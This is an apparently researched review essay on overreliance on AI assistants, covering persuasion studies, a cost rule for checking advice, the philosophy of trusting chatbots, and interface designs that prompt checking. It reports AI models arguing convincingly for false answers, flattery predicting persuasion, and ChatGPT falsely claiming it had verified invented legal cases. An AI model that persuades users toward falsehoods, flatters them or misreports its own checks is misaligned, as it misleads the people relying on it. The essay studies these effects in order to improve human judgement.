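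The human advisers' explanations were often worse than the AI's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. If people respond to the quality of explanations, this would help explain why a good record helped human advisers less. But the AI's messages were also about four times as long and used math far more often, so they looked more authoritative as well as being more accurate.

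### The missing advantage for the truth

An argument for a false answer to a physics question must contain a false premise or a bad step. People who check arguments should find some of these flaws, so true answers should persuade them more often than false ones. If both persuade them equally, any checking they do isn't working. This comparison resembles the argument-quality test, but it varies whether the answer is true rather than how strong the argument is.

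The AI models made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for false answers, and in 7% when they argued for true ones. Yet on the last question of the first experiment, students adopted false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that the advantage for true answers depended on how confident people had been beforehand. It was only about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Most of this difference came from people who were right to begin with. Their chance of being talked out of a correct answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence.

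The arguments seem to have helped confident people. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant came to accept true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time after a conversation. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Their ability to tell true answers from false ones (d′) was about 0.9 with conversations and slightly below zero with hints. Conversation made these students more willing to accept the assistant's answer, but also much better at judging it. This is the strongest evidence in the four experiments that people weigh what an assistant says, although the true answers all came from the always-right assistant and the false ones from the always-wrong one.

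People's own confidence gives them limited protection, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They also usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and on those questions true answers had almost no advantage.

For those unsure people, a missing truth advantage could mean that they didn't test the argument, or that they tested it and couldn't find the flaw. The experiments didn't measure effort, so they can't show which. People high in need for cognition were better at resisting persuasion, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. That fits poorly with lack of knowledge as the whole explanation, though self-rated expertise is a rough measure and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced."

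True answers may have had an advantage partly because the models sometimes abandoned false ones. This happened most often on a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. In 54% of conversations about it, the models abandoned the false claim that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9). Without the conversations in which a model gave up, the overall advantage for true answers was just short of statistical significance (p = .053), but the link with confidence remained.

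True answers also had a clear advantage when people argued for them, succeeding 65% of the time compared with 33% for false ones. When GPT-5 argued, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 than for people, but that difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, it may be harder to notice when better arguers are wrong, and the advantage of true answers could shrink further as models improve.

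### What else persuades

Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with persuasion when the AI disagreed with someone. Appeals to authority appeared in only 6% of conversations and, if anything, were associated with failure to persuade, though that link disappeared when the analysis controlled for other tactics. Flattery was a better predictor of success. When the AI's first message contained flattery, the odds of persuading the person were about 2.5 times as high, even after controlling for how the person had opened the conversation. The study did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference.

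In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 model to persuade a simple bot to choose one of three policies. The bot changed its choice only when it learned facts that mattered to it, so rhetoric could not sway it. When o3 had to find out for itself what the bot knew and valued, it did no better than chance. But with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the person knew and valued.

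Moore and colleagues take this to mean that rhetoric can persuade people even when it isn't planned around what they know and want. People may have been moved by something that had no effect on the bot. But the bot never volunteered information, while a cooperative person might have volunteered what o3 needed. That would have let o3 choose better arguments, so its success with people doesn't prove that they were careless.

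### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by having an assistant give the same advice with strong or weak arguments, and with or without authority cues. None of the experiments above did this. The weak arguments should match the strong ones in length, structure and number of figures. For example, an assistant could advise someone to throw away rice that has been out overnight. The strong argument would be that a toxin can survive reheating. The weak argument would be that the starch firms up and the grains lose moisture, which is also true but has nothing to do with safety. The authority cues could be a confident tone and the phrase "food scientists agree."

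A version with no reasons would show whether weak reasons are better than none. With invented figures for average agreement from 0 to 100, the explanations predict:

| What the assistant writes | People weigh the arguments | The look of reasoning persuades | Cues reduce weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weak reasons, plain wording | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Strong reasons, plain wording | 70 | 65 | 70 |
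| Weak reasons, with cues | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Strong reasons, with cues | 75 | 70 | 70 |

If people weigh an assistant's arguments, strong reasons are more persuasive than weak ones by 25 points, with or without signs of authority. If the appearance of reasoning is what persuades people, weak reasons work as well as strong ones, even when the wording is plain. If signs of authority make people weigh the arguments less, the advantage of strong reasons falls from 25 points to 5 when the assistant sounds authoritative.

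The researchers would need to check beforehand that people who are trying hard can tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. Otherwise, equal agreement with both could again mean that people looked and found nothing. The cues should come before the arguments so they can affect how closely people read. Asking participants to list their thoughts and recording whether they looked anything up would help show why the gap changed.

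The experiment would need a large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in the gap between strong and weak arguments requires about 350 people across the four conditions with reasons. The same chance of detecting a 5-point change requires about 3,100. The experiment should also cover many topics, because the result from a single pair of arguments might be specific to rice.

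## When is it reasonable to follow an assistant without checking?

It is often reasonable to follow an assistant without checking, because nobody has time to check everything and on many subjects the assistant is right more often than the person asking. But many people in these experiments followed wrong advice, often without any sign that they had checked it. Whether to check depends on how much harm an error would do and how likely a check is to prevent it.

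### The case for deference

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) begins with a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation without reviewing the medical literature. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such a patient knows. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) contrasts John Locke, who thought other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge even when true, with Thomas Reid, who thought we are entitled to believe what others tell us. Locke's standard is hard to live by, since even someone who looks up a food agency's page about rice is taking the agency's word about the toxin.

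Sperber and colleagues point out that other people make mistakes no more often than we do and know things we don't. The case for deference is stronger when the adviser is right more often than we are. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70% right, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 320 times. If the person overruled the assistant every time, they would replace about 285 right answers with wrong ones and correct about 35 errors.

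Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational," and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that surrendering to the AI makes sense if it is right, and that ignoring AI would also be a mistake. But people have to decide whether to check before they know whether the AI is right, so they have to base that decision on how likely it is to be right.

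### A rule for checking

Let p be the chance that the advice is right and L the loss from acting on an error. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. A check costs c and has a chance d of catching and correcting an error, so it is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an error would cost $200, a check catches 60% of errors, and checking takes $2 worth of time. If the advice has a 95% chance of being right, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, so it is worth doing. At 99%, a check saves only $1.20, less than the $2 it takes, and the break-even point is about 98.3%.

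In Chaiken's model, people stop thinking once they feel sure enough, and the break-even rule gives a way to calculate how sure they should be. For the same check, the break-even point is 83.3% confidence if an error costs $20 and 99.8% if it costs $2,000.

The value of d depends on the kind of check. A reader who has never heard of the heat-resistant toxin might have a 2% chance of finding the error by rereading the answer about rice. At p = 0.95, rereading saves 20 cents, much less than it costs. If opening a food agency's page would catch the error 90% of the time, it saves $9. This reader should either look up the answer or accept it, because thinking harder would mostly waste time.

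The rule leaves out the possibility that checking leads someone to reject correct advice. In the example with p = 0.95, a check has a net value of $4. If rejecting correct advice also costs $200, that gain disappears once checking leads the person to reject just over 2% of correct advice.

Relying too little on an assistant can lead to worse results, even when the assistant is often wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, among people without incentives or feedback, those who used the assistant on at least two puzzles solved 77.2% of puzzles when it was right and 26.8% when it was wrong. Those who used it at most once solved 47.6% and 41.9%, respectively. If these rates held at other levels of accuracy, frequent users would do better whenever the assistant was right more than about a third of the time. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 75% of the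 puzzles, compared with 47% for the others. But people chose how much to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### What a confident tone should change

In the rule, p is the chance that a particular answer is right, given everything the person knows. A confident tone gives no reason why an answer is true, but it should raise p if it is more common on right answers than on wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

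likelihood ratio = share of right answers that sound confident ÷ share of wrong answers that sound confident

To update p, a reader multiplies the odds that the answer is right by this ratio. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1. If it sounds confident on 96% of its right answers and 24% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 4. A confident answer then has odds of 76 to 1, or a 98.7% chance of being right. Over 1,000 answers, with the same costs as before:

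| Tone | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance of being right | Average saving from a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 912 | 12 | 98.7% | $1.56 |
| Hesitant | 38 | 38 | 50% | $60 |

A reader who knows these figures should check only the answers that sound hesitant and accept those that sound confident. Compared with checking everything, this reduces the number of checks from 1,000 to 76 and the combined cost of checks and uncaught errors from $6,000 to about $5,600.

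If the assistant sounds confident on 96% of its wrong answers too, the ratio is 1. A confident answer is then still 95% likely to be right, and the reader should check it. If confidence is more common on wrong answers than on right ones, a confident answer is less likely to be right than the assistant's average answer. Stated confidence tracks accuracy well in some models and hardly at all in others, so the same tone deserves more weight from some assistants than from others.

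Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a confident tone, technical vocabulary and a tidy layout are each three times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If the three occur independently, they multiply the odds that an answer is right by 27, which raises a 95% chance to 99.8%. If they always appear together, they multiply the odds by only 3, which raises the chance to 98.3%. An assistant's training could easily produce all three at once.

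### Judging the source by the answer

People also use an answer to judge whoever gave it. Collins and colleagues describe two models of how this should work, both using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Someone who hears a claim updates their belief both in the claim and in the source's reliability.

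Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the rice is safe and an 80% chance that the assistant is reliable. The model gives these results:

| What the assistant writes | Belief in that answer, before | Belief in that answer, after | Belief that the assistant is reliable, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rice is safe (wrong) | 90% | 99% | 88% |
| The rice is unsafe (right) | 10% | 50% | 44% |

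The reader reasons soundly in both cases, but judges the assistant to be more reliable after the wrong answer and much less reliable after the right one. Because the reader considers the right answer very unlikely, they would rarely expect it from a reliable source, but would expect it half the time from a source flipping a coin.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised ratings by 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. The drop fits the other model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which people can take a source's claim as evidence that the opposite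 is true.

Another 131 people rated the sources before and after reading their claims. Expected claims raised a source's perceived reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. A replication confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the drop. In a final experiment with 416 people, participants found a neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing if the person making it had earlier said something expected rather than unexpected.

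Collins and colleagues argue that these results conflict with the elaboration likelihood model, because people with nothing at stake used a message's content to judge its source. But people could do this with very little scrutiny, since the messages were bare claims with no arguments to weigh, and it takes little thought to notice that valium is an odd treatment for a cough.

An assistant could gain credibility just by telling people what they already believe, even if nobody checks its answers. Nave says in the conference call that AI tends to tell people what they want to hear. If so, people could come to trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

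### Vigilance without distrust

Sperber and colleagues use "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. They describe it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. People walking down a crowded street trust one another not to collide, but they also pay some attention to where others are going, and more when someone behaves oddly. Similarly, a person can accept most of an assistant's answers without deliberately checking them and still stay alert for strange ones.

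Some experiments suggest that people are less watchful than this. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," and then told them whether each was true. When participants were distracted while learning that a statement was false, they tended to remember it as true, as if they had accepted it at first and the distraction had kept them from correcting it. But in 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found no such automatic acceptance for statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father." Sperber and colleagues conclude that people spend little effort on vigilance when information is irrelevant to them, much as they would if they followed the checking rule when L is small.

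They also say that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. They consider deception the main danger in human communication, and say the value of vigilance about competence depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is (c and d in the rule). Vigilance that evolved to detect liars may work poorly on an assistant, because many of the assistant's errors involve no intention to deceive and give no sign of one.

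Judging competence topic by topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Shaw worries about this in the conference call. Someone who gets good results from AI on coding may start to trust it on mental health, where its accuracy may be very different.

Mercier argues in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that biases make reasoning alone hazardous but can lead to a sensible division of work when people argue with one another. This suggests that discussing an answer with someone who disagrees may be a better check than thinking about it alone. Arguing with the assistant itself is riskier. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversation helped students tell true answers from false ones, but it also led many of them to abandon correct answers they had been sure of.

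### Magnus's objection

The rule is useful only if people can estimate p. The philosopher Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the usual ways of judging an unfamiliar source fail for chatbots:

| What people consider | The problem with chatbots |
|---|---|
| The source's authority | A chatbot has a model of what people write, with no independent connection to the world |
| Expert style | Training produces the style whether or not the content is right |
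| Plausibility | Readers can reject absurd claims, but guesses and firm assertions look alike |
| Accuracy on things they already know | Being right about one topic is little indication of what will happen on the next |
| Agreement between sources | Other chatbots add little, and someone using traditional sources may not need a chatbot |

In people, an expert style is some evidence of expertise, because someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually learns some physics along the way. Magnus argues that this doesn't hold for chatbots, and that they express confidence independently of the claims they make. On this view, an expert style and a confident tone are about as likely when a chatbot is wrong as when it is right, so neither is much evidence that its advice is correct.

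Magnus also gives an example of how testing a chatbot on a familiar topic can mislead. In 2023, ChatGPT could answer a question about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, well but then get the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis wrong, a closely related idea known by that name in only a few papers. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did.

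The best reply is that a measured success rate can justify relying on a source that has no beliefs or intentions. People rely on thermometers this way, and Magnus is willing to believe a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar position, with conditions for warranted reliance that include that the system is accurate, that it can signal when its reliability is limited, and that users can in practice inspect and contest the basis of an answer. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a system that is reliable on average can still fail to flag the case in which it is wrong.

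Magnus objects that no single success rate exists, because accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the question. But that is a reason to measure accuracy separately for different models and kinds of question. Some of the argument is also out of date. Several recent models can estimate how likely they are to be right with fair accuracy, so their stated confidence is some guide to whether their claims are true. When one of the lawyers in the *Mata* case asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, it said it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. Many assistants can now search and give links for the reader to open.

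*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a position between these two. It argues that a language model inherits human testimony but not the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim. That testimony supports a model's answer only if the corrections people made to fit the facts survive both the selection of text and the model's training. On this view, a model's answers could deserve trust on subjects where those corrections survived, but not on others.

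In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI is an unsafe source, so people can't gain knowledge by trusting it. Epistemologists usually call a belief unsafe if it could easily have been false. But people often act sensibly without knowledge in this strict sense, as when they leave an umbrella at home because the chance of rain is 1%. Even if Pritchard is right about knowledge, it could still be reasonable to follow an assistant's advice when an error would do little harm.

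Magnus concedes that the argument does not prove that chatbots can't be trusted. The argument's most lasting point is that readers can't estimate p well just by looking at an answer.

### When the assistant is better than the professionals

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right on 80% and the physicians on 47%.

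On cases like these, a generalist who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would usually make things worse. But the AI was wrong on 17% to 20% of the cases, and a wrong diagnosis can cost far more than $200, so its diagnoses are well worth checking. The physician's own opinion is a weak check, and another test or a specialist would probably catch more errors.

As assistants improve, their errors become rarer and may also become harder to notice, since the obvious ones are likely to disappear first. People are also worse at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Suppose that better accuracy halves the chance that a check catches an error:

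| Assistant's accuracy | Chance that a check catches an error | Average cost per answer without checking | Average cost per answer with checking | Checks needed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | $10.00 | $6.00 | 33 |
| 99.5% | 30% | $1.00 | $2.70 | 667 |

Someone who never checks the better assistant loses less than someone who carefully checks every answer from the weaker one. With the better assistant, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $1,300. People who check that rarely may be out of practice when they need to check. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which physicians performed worse unaided after repeatedly using AI in endoscopy. The rule applies to each answer separately, so it leaves out any benefit of keeping such skills.

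Personal experience is also a poor way to tell an assistant that needs checking from one that doesn't. Suppose someone checks 20 answers and has a 60% chance of catching each error. They have a 54% chance of finding no errors if the assistant is right 95% of the time, and an 89% chance if it is right 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 answer in 100 is wrong, they would need to check about 500 answers without finding an error. Few people will do that for one assistant on one subject, so most have to rely on accuracy figures someone else has measured.

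## Which interface designs make people check, and at what cost?

Few people will audit hundreds of answers, but a company can change how an assistant presents each one. A design can give people more reason to think. *Raising the Stakes* (2024), for example, found that people relied on AI advice more appropriately when each mistake cost them part of a bonus. A design can also make checking easier by linking to sources, or show the assistant's view only after people have formed their own. Each approach has reduced overreliance in some experiments, but sometimes people also rejected correct advice more often.

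### Thinking before the advice arrives

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before or while they receive advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten and chose a replacement. The simulated AI advising them misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

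Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the share of ingredient choices that were correct. The middle row is estimated from the other two.

| Meals | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
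|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of choices that followed its advice from 64% to 48%. Accuracy on those meals rose, but by a little less than half the amount the bad advice had lowered it. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another.

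Forcing seems to have helped some people tell good advice from bad. If they had only ignored the AI more often, enough to get 27% right when it was wrong, their accuracy when it was right would have fallen to about 57%, but the estimate is 67%. Forcing still did not reliably change accuracy across all the meals, because the gain on wrong advice roughly matched the loss on right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than others, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct ingredient choices rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement (2% to 11%, against 3% to 6%), but almost everyone did badly on it. The paper also analyzed each group separately,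 which does not show that the gains differed.

People found the forcing designs more complex, though not more mentally demanding. On average, their ratings of trust and willingness to use the designs were not reliably lower, but both were lower among people high in need for cognition. People who did better when the advice was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

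A later face-matching experiment found a clearer drawback. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI's advice only on request, or only when it disagreed with their own decision. Delaying the advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can make people stubborn. Campagner and colleagues (2026) examined four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. They found automation bias, a tendency to go along with a machine, but also self-anchoring, in which clinicians stuck to their own first judgment. People who commit to an answer first may resist good advice as well as bad.

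### Prompts to question a plan

Assistants often show a plan before starting a longer task, and people can approve it as carelessly as any other answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

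Before giving feedback, one group took short quizzes on the assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

People who took the assumptions quizzes accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. Those two groups differed reliably, but neither differed reliably from the group with no exercise. There was no sign that the exercises made people reject sound work. The group with no exercise rejected it most often, though the difference was not reliable.

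In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions quizzes instead roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise. This analysis also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. If it was, the quizzes helped. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

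People's impressions were again misleading. They rated the combined exercises most helpful, even though combining them did not reliably reduce overreliance.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations could help people find an AI's errors or just make it look competent. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not make people and the AI more accurate together.

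Written explanations from language models can have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people facts about a person or a student and asked them to predict the person's income bracket or whether the student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

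People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance seems to have been on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not reliably increase reliance. They slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, and the extra time did not improve accuracy.

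Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an AI's advice easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Testing a suggestion in a hard maze takes a lot of work because people have to trace a route. Highlighting the AI's route made errors easy to see, and people then followed fewer wrong suggestions. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes, which people could readily check without it. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Higher pay for accuracy also reduced overreliance.

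This fits the rule that a check is worth making when its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. In the rice example, quoting a food agency on the heat-resistant toxin beside the answer would let a reader see the error in seconds. Another sentence about how heat kills bacteria would not make the error easier to find.

In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) with the fictional assistant Theta, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding explanations to answers that already had links undid much of the links' benefit. In an earlier study, people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took contradictions within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. An explanation can therefore expose an error if it contains a visible flaw, but a consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives readers no such clue.

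### Assistants that ask questions or argue the other side

An assistant can also leave part of the reasoning to the person. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) recommends this over giving people a finished recommendation. In 2023 Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. People spotted more flawed statements when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it explained the flaw. However, the AI was always correct, so the experiment does not show that such questions help people catch the AI's own mistakes.

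Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes related work on teaching by Makransky and colleagues, in which a chatbot that prompted students to connect ideas and explain their reasoning led to better test results than traditional instruction. That comparison does not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

An assistant that argues both sides gives people something to compare. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check factual claims using explanations from ChatGPT. One version explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. That version reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but people did not do significantly better with it than with ordinary search results. Both arguments came from the same model, so a reader who lacked the relevant fact still had to choose between two fluent arguments.

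Many questions from assistants are meant instead to find out what the user wants. OpenAI and Anthropic document products that can ask these clarifying questions before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect checking. The 180 participants made everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock and arranging to have it installed within a week. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded. Two of every three responses broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks.

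| Measure | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a response with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions accepted more responses of both kinds. They were no worse at telling the two kinds apart (d′ was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for people who had not answered questions), and the difference in naming errors could be due to chance. They also spent less time reviewing, which may be because they scrutinized the responses less or because the responses fitted their preferences better. The other group received options picked at random and may have spent some of the extra time on parts they disliked.

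Results within the question group point more directly to a problem. People accepted 60% of responses when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They also named the error less often when the assistant had asked about its topic (23% against 37%). Being asked about installation, for example, may have made people feel that the assistant was handling it properly. Preferences complicate this comparison too, because the options on other topics were random, which gave people another reason to recheck those parts. When Zheng and colleagues explained the errors afterward, people were about equally likely to say they had noticed each kind.

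### Designs tested side by side

Interface designs are hard to compare across experiments because the tasks differ so much. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three designs on the same tasks with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing GPT-4o's advice.

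One group's advice ended with a reminder that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." Another group's advice had the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. A third group's advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out. A comparison group saw ordinary advice.

Bo and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was better than their own, and divided that by how often they switched when it was not. On the logic questions, only the reminder reliably raised this ratio, with people following more good advice and less bad advice. With the highlighting or the missing answer, people followed less bad advice but also tended to follow less good advice. None of the designs raised the ratio on the jar task, and people took significantly longer when the answer was left out.

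The ratio can rise even when people are no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who follows 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice has a ratio of 2. If they become warier but no more discerning, the figures might fall to 63% and 23%, which would raise the ratio to about 2.7. The reminder's result is more convincing because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. But it was one success among several comparisons, each person answered only two logic questions, and final accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups.

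It is also surprising that a reminder worked here when a disclaimer about a chatbot's sunscreen advice did almost nothing. The reminder was an instruction at the end of the advice. The participants had also just worked on the question, so they had their own answer to compare with the advice.

Every group in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, but people still used the advice badly. On the logic questions, they scored 36.0% alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have scored about 50% if they had copied the AI every time, and 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

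Literature reviews have found no design that works everywhere. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that one made it worse, and six found no explicit effect. Nearly all the studies tested novices. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that getting people to engage with advice helps but has drawbacks, and that research has largely neglected realistic decisions.

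### When fewer errors are worth the lost advice

A design can reduce overreliance by making people follow less advice of every kind, or by helping them tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring the losses from following the wrong amount of advice separately from the losses from failing to tell good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns against treating a change in reliance as a change in the quality of decisions.

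Suppose a design adds g correct decisions for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and loses b for every 100 pieces of right advice. If all mistakes are equally bad, it helps when

share of advice that is wrong > b ÷ (g + b)

In the meal experiment, forcing added 19 correct decisions per 100 when the AI was wrong and lost an estimated 5 per 100 when it was right. At those rates, forcing would improve decisions overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, so forcing made little difference.

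If the same rates held for an assistant that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would add about 10 correct decisions per 1,000 answers and lose about 48. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a drug dose but probably not of a film recommendation. This threshold is uncertain because the estimated number of lost correct decisions is uncertain.

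Using a forcing step selectively could improve the balance between correct decisions gained and lost. Suppose a system could pick out 100 of those 1,000 answers that contained 30 of the 50 errors. Forcing people to think about only those 100 would add about 6 correct decisions, lose about 4, and interrupt people a tenth as often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest choosing the cases based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition.

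An interface might also use people's behavior to decide when to step in. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with an assistant that gave them planted misinformation. People who used more of the misinformation in their work tended to skip the task instructions, paste whole blocks of text and keep returning to the assistant's responses. Some hesitated and asked the assistant a follow-up question, but still accepted the false claim. People who caught more of the errors read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

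These are correlations, and the setting encouraged reliance because participants had limited time and were told to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues propose interventions that respond to such behavior but did not test any. An interface that reacted to pasting would also interrupt people who had already checked the text.

Making answers easier to check avoids the trade-off more directly. Adding links to Theta's answers did this when the answers came without an explanation, although most people never opened a link.

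### Beyond a single session

Most of these experiments were short. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, and the typical participant finished Bo and colleagues' tasks in about 10 minutes and Zheng and colleagues' in 17. With longer use, people may stop noticing a reminder that they noticed at first. Bo and colleagues compare this problem to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They suggest varying the reminders or showing them only when errors are especially likely.

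Forcing steps could lose their effect in a similar way. People who must answer before seeing the advice can type anything, and people who must wait 30 seconds can look at their phones. But regularly answering first might also help people keep skills that let them catch errors later. These experiments were too short to show which effect is larger.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) reports that AI systems that offer clinicians a second opinion often fail to save time or improve accuracy outside the laboratory. These failures do not always depend on how closely clinicians check the advice. One case the paper cites is a Google system that screened for eye disease in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused much of the trouble.

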